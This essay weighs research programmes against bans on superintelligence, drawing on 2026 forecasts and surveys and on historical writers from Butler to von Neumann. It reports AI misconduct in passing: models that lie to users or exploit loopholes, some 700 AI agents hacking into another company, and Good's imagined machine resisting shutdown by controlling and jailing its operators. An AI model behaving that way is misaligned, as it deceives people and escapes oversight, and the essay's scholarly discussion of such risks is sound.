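# Research or prohibition: two responses to the uncertain risk of superintelligence

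## What do "research programme" and "prohibition" mean here?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no general agreement that one exists yet. Since the 1950s, people who expected machines to outthink humans have disagreed about what to do while the size of the danger is unknown. One response is a research programme, meaning organised, funded inquiry into how dangerous advanced AI is and how to make it safe. The other is a prohibition, or ban, meaning a legally binding rule that forbids anyone to build superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

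### The vocabulary of the dispute

Sources differ on where superintelligence begins. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as a system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a similar definition but distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. They expect AGI to come first, and MIRI wants the building of superintelligence halted. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 5.9%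 thought superintelligence did.

AGI matters to the argument because it might start an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability that follows when machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed controllable, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years of its start. Small versions of the loop exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes, though such results do not by themselves demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

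Good's condition is roughly what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A modern system's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights set by an automated training process, and developers do not write it line by line. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can adjust the weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with certainty why a system made a particular choice. They also note that easier problems remain unsolved, since some models still exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. They offer this as intuition for why alignment is hard, not as proof.

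Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Regulators like to use training compute because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. It is an imperfect measure of capability, since better algorithms and data yield a stronger model from the same compute.

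### From study to permanent ban

The most permissive policy lets companies keep building AI while somebody studies the risk. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes such an arrangement in the United States in late 2026, a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen their most capable models before release. Because the partnership is voluntary, a worrying result does not by itself stop a company from developing or releasing a model.

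Under licensing, a government can examine a proposed AI system and refuse to allow it. Scher and colleagues mention licensing as an alternative to their own plan, but that plan also includes a form of licensing, since authorities would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

A pause is a temporary halt to some AI work, voluntary or imposed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

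A conditional prohibition makes building superintelligence illegal by default, until somebody shows that certain conditions hold. If that takes a long time or the evidence is in doubt, the ban continues. The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025, whose tens of thousands of signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. MIRI's draft agreement is another example, because its ban could last for decades but is meant to end.

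A permanent prohibition has no such exit. The nearest well-known proposal is the computer scientist Bill Joy's "relinquishment", which means giving up the pursuit of certain knowledge because it is too dangerous.

A policy can combine research with prohibition, so the two are not opposite ends of a single scale. Research bears on what people know about the danger, while a prohibition settles what they may do in the meantime. A conditional prohibition more or less has to include research, because if the ban lifts only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, somebody must be doing the science. Conversely, a research programme with no power over developers could establish that a system is dangerous without affecting what they build.

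AI researchers seem to treat how much safety research to do and how fast to develop AI as separate questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports the latest survey by AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Of the respondents, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. Asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

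The two policies conflict in places. Some safety research needs large models to experiment on, and a cap on training compute limits the models researchers can train. MIRI's draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, since these would let a developer train more capable models with the compute still allowed. Whoever drafts a ban therefore has to decide which research counts as making AI safer and which counts as making it more capable.

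### What AI could do by late 2026

For most of its history, this debate was about machines that nobody was close to building, but some results from 2026 make it harder to say that nobody is close now.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours on April 20. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

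The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another AI company to solve a problem. This alarmed people who had been unconcerned by benchmark scores, because it was evidence of both capability and poor alignment.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He credits Anthropic's model Claude with the crucial steps. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean can confirm that the argument proves the statement written in the file, but people still have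 to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the announcement historic and said the road to real understanding was long, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. By the end of the month Anthropic had cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, which already treats the hypothesis as proved.

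None of this amounts to superintelligence. Software can check whether an answer is right in Lean mathematics and benchmark software tasks, but not in most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for tidy problems. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, in which the systems handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply.

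### When might it arrive?

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting the dates of different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction. The AI Futures Project published one set of dates in April, in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and a much earlier set in November. Eli Lifland's own April figure comes from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

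| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026). Lifland's: mid-2030 (AI Productivity) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
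| AGI | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, expert median 2050 and superforecaster median 2047 (Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 (AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in Portfolio) |

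Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, because AGI is a far more demanding test and 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two expert medians gives, very roughly, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But forecasters also have real disagreements. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. The institute's experts give AGI a one-in-four chance by 2039, again assuming it arrives before 2100.

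Neither group's record justifies much confidence in its dates. The institute's median expert expected the METR record at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos had nearly reached that in May. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. It first became known for a scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027, then moved superintelligence to 2034, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his date for the automated coder forward from late 2029, partly because he now thought a one-year task horizon would be enough, rather than the three years he had required before. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date by about half a year.

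The November revision rests mainly on a METR report from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at less than 4%. They responded by moving their forecasts earlier, which seems like the right direction, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. All their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

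Other readers of the same report reached different conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam finds that the length of tasks AI handles reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts imply.

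The wording of a survey question can change a forecast by half a century. The forecast year for a 50% chance that all tasks would be open to automation was 2042, but it moved to 2098 when AI Impacts asked about all occupations instead. AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large.

### How likely is disaster?

The AI Impacts survey is also the main source for the much-repeated figure of 10%. It went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The median respondent put the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% a year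 earlier. The newer answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect this year's events, although AI Impacts published them only in September 2026.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that respondents got one of three versions of the extinction question at random, and that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. This answers the worry about wording fairly well, but does less to address the worry about who responds. Nine in ten of those invited did not, and Dietterich's refusal is an example of how the questions might put off sceptics.

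The study of a public event at Harvard University shows how much the choice of respondents matters. The audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk from AI, and before hearing any speaker they gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question.

Some prominent people give estimates similar to the survey's. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks talk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read, according to TVW.

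Another 10% figure refers to a much milder outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. NDTV gives the overall probability as 10% within five years if safeguards do not improve. Catastrophe here means over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack would qualify.

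The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, is before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group declined to give a number because too little is known. Their refusal is understandable, because there are no past superintelligences from which to compute a frequency. Every percentage here is therefore a judgement, and people may agree on 10% partly because it is a round number.

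## Did those who first warned of machine takeover want the work stopped?

Between 1863 and 2000, a few writers warned that machines might come to rule or replace people, and both sides of the present dispute can cite them as forerunners. They usually made clear what they expected to go wrong, but it is often much less clear what they wanted done about it, and several did not want the work stopped.

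### Butler's war on the machines

The oldest of these warnings is also the fiercest. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". It applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler observed that clocks had shrunk into watches, much as the huge early vertebrates had given way to smaller and better-organised descendants. He argued that machines were advancing far faster than animals ever had, so people would in time become the inferior race.

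Butler describes a future in which people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would probably be better off than in their present wild state, because the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and reproduction. He nevertheless ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He adds that objecting that this is impossible only proves that the servitude has already begun.

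The letter grew into part of a novel, Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), in which a traveller finds a country that destroyed its machines about five hundred years earlier. A learned treatise had persuaded the Erewhonians to do it, and the resulting civil war is said to have killed half the population. Its writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any machine then in existence, and wants to destroy the more advanced ones while they are still harmless and people still can. He concedes that a total ban would go too far, since people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would die out in six weeks.

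The Erewhonians therefore had to choose a cutoff date. After a long quarrel over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used, they decided to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. An Erewhonian author on the other side argued that machines were extra limbs people had made for themselves, rather than rivals. The opponents of machinery also made an exception for weapons during the civil war, when they used every known improvement and invented several more. Some centuries later, when nobody seriously considered bringing the machines back, scholars collected the surviving fragments and worked out what each had done.

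This fictional account of a ban covers a surprising amount of what a real one would involve, including a threshold, a military exemption and a dispute about how much of ordinary life depends on the forbidden thing. Still, it would be a mistake to read it as a policy. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, lists the 1863 letter as recommending that people give up machine technology. That reads Butler's satire too literally. He enjoys making the anti-machine argument and mocking the people who act on it, and it is hard to tell from either text what he thought a government should do.

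### Turing expects the machines to take control

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them "to take control" at some stage, as in Butler's novel.

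Alan Turing warned in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951 that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to that of being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called remote but not astronomically remote.

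Neither text proposes a policy. Turing expected people to try to stop the work, and he was not sympathetic to them. He predicted great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced since the days of Galileo, and more from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He said the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. This is about as close as he comes to a recommendation, and it resembles a research programme more than a ban, although the research would consist of people struggling to keep up with the machines.

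Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant all this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the prediction of machine control as comic-strip stuff. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as gentle mockery, with a serious edge, of people who panic about AI. On another reading, Turing's target was a particular class of powerful intellectuals, whom he rather looked forward to seeing outclassed. None of these readings has him proposing to restrain anybody. Whatever his tone, the talk at least shows that he regarded the danger as a proper cause for anxiety.

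### Wiener refuses to help, and refuses to suppress

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living beings, had to decide in practice whether to share dangerous knowledge. After the Second World War, a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper on controlled missiles that Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*.

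His reasons were specific to the weapon and to the people who would control it. He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect American ones. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he no longer saw sharing scientific information as necessarily innocent. He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He therefore did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

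Wiener knew his refusal was only a formal protest, since the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. But it gave him a chance to raise the moral question in public and invite other scientists to decide for themselves. He also attacked official secrecy in the letter, arguing that if wartime restrictions on what scientists could tell one another continued in peacetime, they would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He was willing to censor himself but would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

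Fenwick (1947) saw the weakness in Wiener's refusal straight away. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper *Labor Action*, he called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". He added that people with lower moral standards than Wiener's, but more consistent logic, had attacked it successfully.

Wiener took up the broader question in the same year, in a passage of his book *Cybernetics* since reposted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). He wrote that Butler's rule of the machines was no longer a metaphor, and the danger he described was mostly economic and political. Computers joined to artificial sense organs and motors would make factories without workers possible. Just as the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, this one would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions, until the average person had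 nothing to sell that was worth buying. Power would become more concentrated, and in Wiener's view it always ends up in the hands of the most unscrupulous.

Wiener wrote that scientists "do not even have the choice of suppressing" these developments, because they belong to the age. Suppression, he argued, would only put the subject into the hands of "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He advised scientists to make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading, and to keep their own efforts to fields remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. He had also tried to warn the labour unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations listened sympathetically, but he concluded that union officials were trained for disputes about wages and conditions and unprepared for a question of this size. Some colleagues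 hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh the contribution cybernetics made to concentrated power, which Wiener called "a very slight hope".

The two positions seem to conflict. If withdrawing from a field leaves it to worse people, then withholding the missile paper did the same on a small scale, and Fenwick may have had this kind of inconsistency in mind. The positions fit together better if Wiener withheld the paper because he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, whether or not his refusal saved any of them. He also saw no good use for missiles, whereas cybernetics had great possibilities for good and evil, so the case for abandoning cybernetics was weaker. He seems to have acted on this distinction. According to a note in the 1989 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he refused military work during the Cold War while proposing non-military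 models of cybernetics.

Wiener's argument against suppression concerned what "any of us", meaning the scientists in the field, could achieve by keeping quiet. If the careful scientists leave and nobody else has to, the careless ones take over the field. If a law bound everyone, the argument would apply only to the extent that people evaded the law. Wiener did not discuss such a law in this passage, but his pessimism about who held power suggests he would not have expected much from one.

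### Understanding has to keep pace with the machine

By the end of 1959, Wiener could explain more precisely how a machine could escape control without anyone deliberately misusing it. He did so in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The paper begins with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that somebody has not put into it. People who believe this also tend to assume that they can step in at any time and change the machine's course.

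Wiener's main counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and uses those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines played markedly better than their programmers. They were still clumsy in the endgame and could consider only a fixed list of features, but Wiener thought that their makers no longer had completely effective control of them.

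People might eventually understand any part of such a machine's behaviour. But machines act much faster than people do, and working out what a machine is doing may take longer than the task itself, in which case criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener concluded that, to ward off disaster, human understanding of machines should in general develop in step with their performance.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. In Wiener's example, an owner sets a bottle factory to maximum productivity and is bankrupted by a vast stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen without any malfunction, and the factory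 does not need to be very intelligent.

The factory also illustrates a problem with instructions. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener thought that machines would carry out instructions just as literally. He also thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to start a nuclear war. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire".

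Wiener thought that making machines more intelligent would make the problem worse. He compared them to slaves, whose owners wanted them to be intelligent enough to be useful but also completely obedient. He argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible, and that a clever Greek slave must often have directed his duller Roman master. He expected the human brain to keep an advantage at some level of reasoning for a long time, but thought that level would keep rising, bringing Butler's catastrophe nearer.

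Wiener accepts the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denies that it justifies "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. He says scientists must use their full imagination to examine where those powers may lead, but he does not propose a law, an authority or a halt to the work.

Wiener's requirement that understanding keep pace with the machines' performance is more demanding than this advice, but he does not say what to do when understanding falls behind. People could put more effort into understanding the machines, or hold back the machines' performance until understanding catches up. The paper is mainly about the use of machines that are too fast to correct, which would suggest restricting what people do with them before restricting what people build, but he does not say so explicitly.

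### Samuel's reply

The best-known objection came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, and was printed in *Science* in September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human beings are as mechanical as the machine.

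Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he was right that it had no desires of its own, but his reply misses much of Wiener's point. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Wiener expected trouble from what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, because a rule the programmer understands can produce a strategy he doesn't. Samuel's reply is also harder to defend for present systems, whose behaviour comes from billions of weights that no programmer chose.

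Wiener himself had once said something similar, writing in a 1952 paper that machines posed no danger from an independent will, only from our own stupidities in material form. Samuel quotes this passage with some approval in comments he drafted in March 1981. He had not changed his mind since *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), where he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the draft of *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and found his fears largely unjustified. In a revision, he softened this to an obsession, which he said recent developments would have greatly increased had Wiener foreseen them.

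Samuel's historical evidence partly supports him, since computers had done much good by 1981 and had not taken over anything. But he also says that Wiener was relatively calm in 1952 because Wiener wrongly believed computers would always be severely limited. If so, the discovery that they could do more gave Wiener a reason to worry more.

Wiener returned to Samuel's program in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion whose preface he signed in August 1963. There he says more cautiously that the program "learns, or at least appears to learn". He then asks whether a creator can play a real game, one he might lose, against his own creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. An inventor who plays against a learning machine is in that position. Wiener also warns scientists against taboos, saying they ought to entertain heretical and forbidden opinions experimentally,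 even if they finally reject them. Given that warning, it would be strange to enlist him in a campaign against studying intelligent machines, though a person could consistently defend the freedom to think about a machine and oppose building it.

### Good changes his mind about the danger

In 1949 lectures, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that above a certain level of complexity, automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive. In 1959, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied the idea to intelligence. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good says that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

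I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, and he thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century. Most of the paper is about how to do it, and he gives little argument for the opening claim. If the claim is true, banning the work would itself put human survival at risk.

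Five years later, in 1970, he paid more attention to safety. He wrote that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too soon to consider it. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he wanted somebody to start an association to do this. His proposal is the clearest forerunner of a research programme among the early proposals.

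Good also explained why switching off the power might fail. Turing had mentioned the switch as something that might keep machines subservient, and Wiener had worried that people would not know when to use it. Good imagined a machine protecting itself by recommending who should operate it, seeing that they were well paid, replacing them with robots, and having its opponents ridiculed and eventually locked up. He concluded that people had to monitor the machines' motivation, if possible, just as they should monitor that of politicians.

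In 1982, Good noted that 2,500 years of philosophy had not produced the ethics we would want to build into a machine. He could not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks about motivation, since people would have little reason to trust the answers of a machine whose aims were still in question. Some alignment researchers today have a similar hope that AI systems will help to align their successors.

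Good's reported reversal comes from a single source, a short account of his life that he wrote in the third person when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society in 1998. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. James Barrat, a documentary maker, obtained a copy from Good's assistant after Good's death and printed part of it in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). In it, Good recalls that he wrote his sentence about survival during the Cold War, and suspects that "survival" should now be replaced by "extinction". He thinks international competition means that people cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and he compares humanity to lemmings.

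The evidence is only a few sentences, which he wrote in his eighties and which became public after his death, but they are his own words and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. They show that his estimate of the danger changed. He does not ask anyone to stop the work, because he does not think stopping is possible.

Other writers had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. In 1966, Cade predicted that any nation led by a superior machine intelligence would dominate the rest, so somebody would sooner or later build one, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere". In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but still saw very little choice but to rush towards them. He argued that a more capable culture could better survive plagues, asteroids and the eventual death of the sun. This is a weak reason to hurry, because most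 of these dangers are either very rare or very distant, and a delay of several decades would hardly affect the chance of surviving them.

### Two early arguments for restraint

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about how readily people trusted machines that understood nothing. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. Users confided in it, and some psychiatrists seriously proposed automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain things, even if they can.

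He singled out two kinds of work. The first was projects he found disgusting in themselves, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, or putting a machine in a role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people. The second was work that could easily have irreversible side effects nobody could fully foresee. He thought researchers should not begin such work without a pressing need that nothing else could meet. His example was speech recognition, which he feared would make it easier for governments to listen in on telephone calls.

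John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent in his review, *An Unreasonable Book*. His most serious objection was that moralising which is both vehement and vague invites abuse by existing authorities or new political movements. Anyone drafting a prohibition has to take this objection seriously, because although a person can decline a project out of disgust, a law based on disgust would leave researchers unsure what they may do and let officials decide afterwards.

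McCarthy's objection has less force against Weizenbaum's main aim, which was for scientists to take responsibility for their own choice of work. The later uses of speech recognition partly support both men. It now helps people who cannot type or hear, a benefit that Weizenbaum's rule might have denied them, but it has also made recorded conversation far easier to search. Weizenbaum thought that people would hand over their judgement to machines that had none, not that machines would take over.

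Bill Joy's argument came closer to a demand for prohibition. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* in April 2000. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. He expected computers by about 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for intelligent robots that would replace humanity. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

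Joy's relinquishment applies to the pursuit of knowledge itself, because controlling materials will not help much if knowledge is the dangerous ingredient. He cited as precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that verification would be difficult and would conflict with privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of ethics and to blow the whistle when necessary, and he could imagine being morally obliged to stop his own work.

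Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he rejected broad relinquishment, arguing that it would deprive people of great benefits, require something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on building nanomachines that can reproduce in the natural environment, and wanted much more spending on defences. But he acknowledged that nothing could give absolute protection against strong artificial intelligence, so his case for defensive research is weakest for the one technology of the three that concerns superintelligence.

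The argument that a ban would drive the work underground is Wiener's 1948 warning applied to a law. It depends on how easily people can do the work in secret. Joy and Kurzweil both assumed that small groups could develop dangerous technologies with little equipment, but this assumption has not held up well for AI. Frontier training still requires so many chips that people enforcing a ban could monitor the hardware, at least for now, though better algorithms could change this.

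John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy in 2000. They thought he had extrapolated from present technology to future disaster without taking society into account. Public protest had already checked nuclear power and genetically modified food, which had once looked unstoppable. They were also sceptical about robots, which they thought lacked the social existence that makes human intelligence what it is.

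The point about society is a good one, but it is not an argument against restraint. People have to bring about protests and regulations, and an essay calling for relinquishment is one way a society responds. The scepticism about robots is less convincing now that hundreds of AI agents have worked together to break into a company, although this still falls short of a social life.

### Who can claim them today?

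People who fear AI often claim Wiener as their forerunner. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces an old newspaper headline about him, "Machines That Think Held Evil". The "alarmist" label fits his view of the danger but is misleading about what he recommended. Supporters of research can cite his statement that suppression would hand the field to the worst engineers, and his defence of forbidden opinions. Those who favour a ban can cite his requirement that understanding keep pace with performance, and his contempt for rushing ahead. If understanding has fallen far behind, as many alignment researchers believe, that requirement is a reason to slow down. Wiener did not draw this conclusion himself, and anyone who draws it today should say that it is their own.

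I. J. Good belongs more to the research side because of his 1970 proposal. His last known opinion supports neither side, since he had come to expect extinction and thought it impossible to prevent. Turing recommended nothing, and Weizenbaum proposed limits to address a different danger. Only Joy clearly asked society to give up a line of work that might lead to superhuman machines, but he left open what the rule would forbid and who would enforce it, and he wanted it to cover much more than AI.

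What these writers recommended favours research over prohibition, but only slightly. Several of them opposed or ignored prohibition because they thought it could not work, and von Neumann took the same view of dangerous technologies in general in 1955. That is a judgement about politics, and their insight into machines does not make them authorities on it. The silence of the others is also weak evidence, because a government that wanted to ban superintelligence in 1951 or 1960 would have found little to prohibit except programs that played checkers or weak chess.

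## Was von Neumann right that dangerous technologies cannot be banned?

The most careful early case against prohibition is John von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955. It is about nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate, and has almost nothing to do with intelligent machines. According to The Free Press, the magazine had asked a group of prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, and most of them were much more optimistic than von Neumann.

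### A planet with no room left

Von Neumann thought that technical progress had been fairly safe for two centuries because there was room for it to spread. Faster machines had mostly let people act on a larger scale in the same time, so each advance affected a wider area. By 1955 that area was close to the size of the earth. Von Neumann wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

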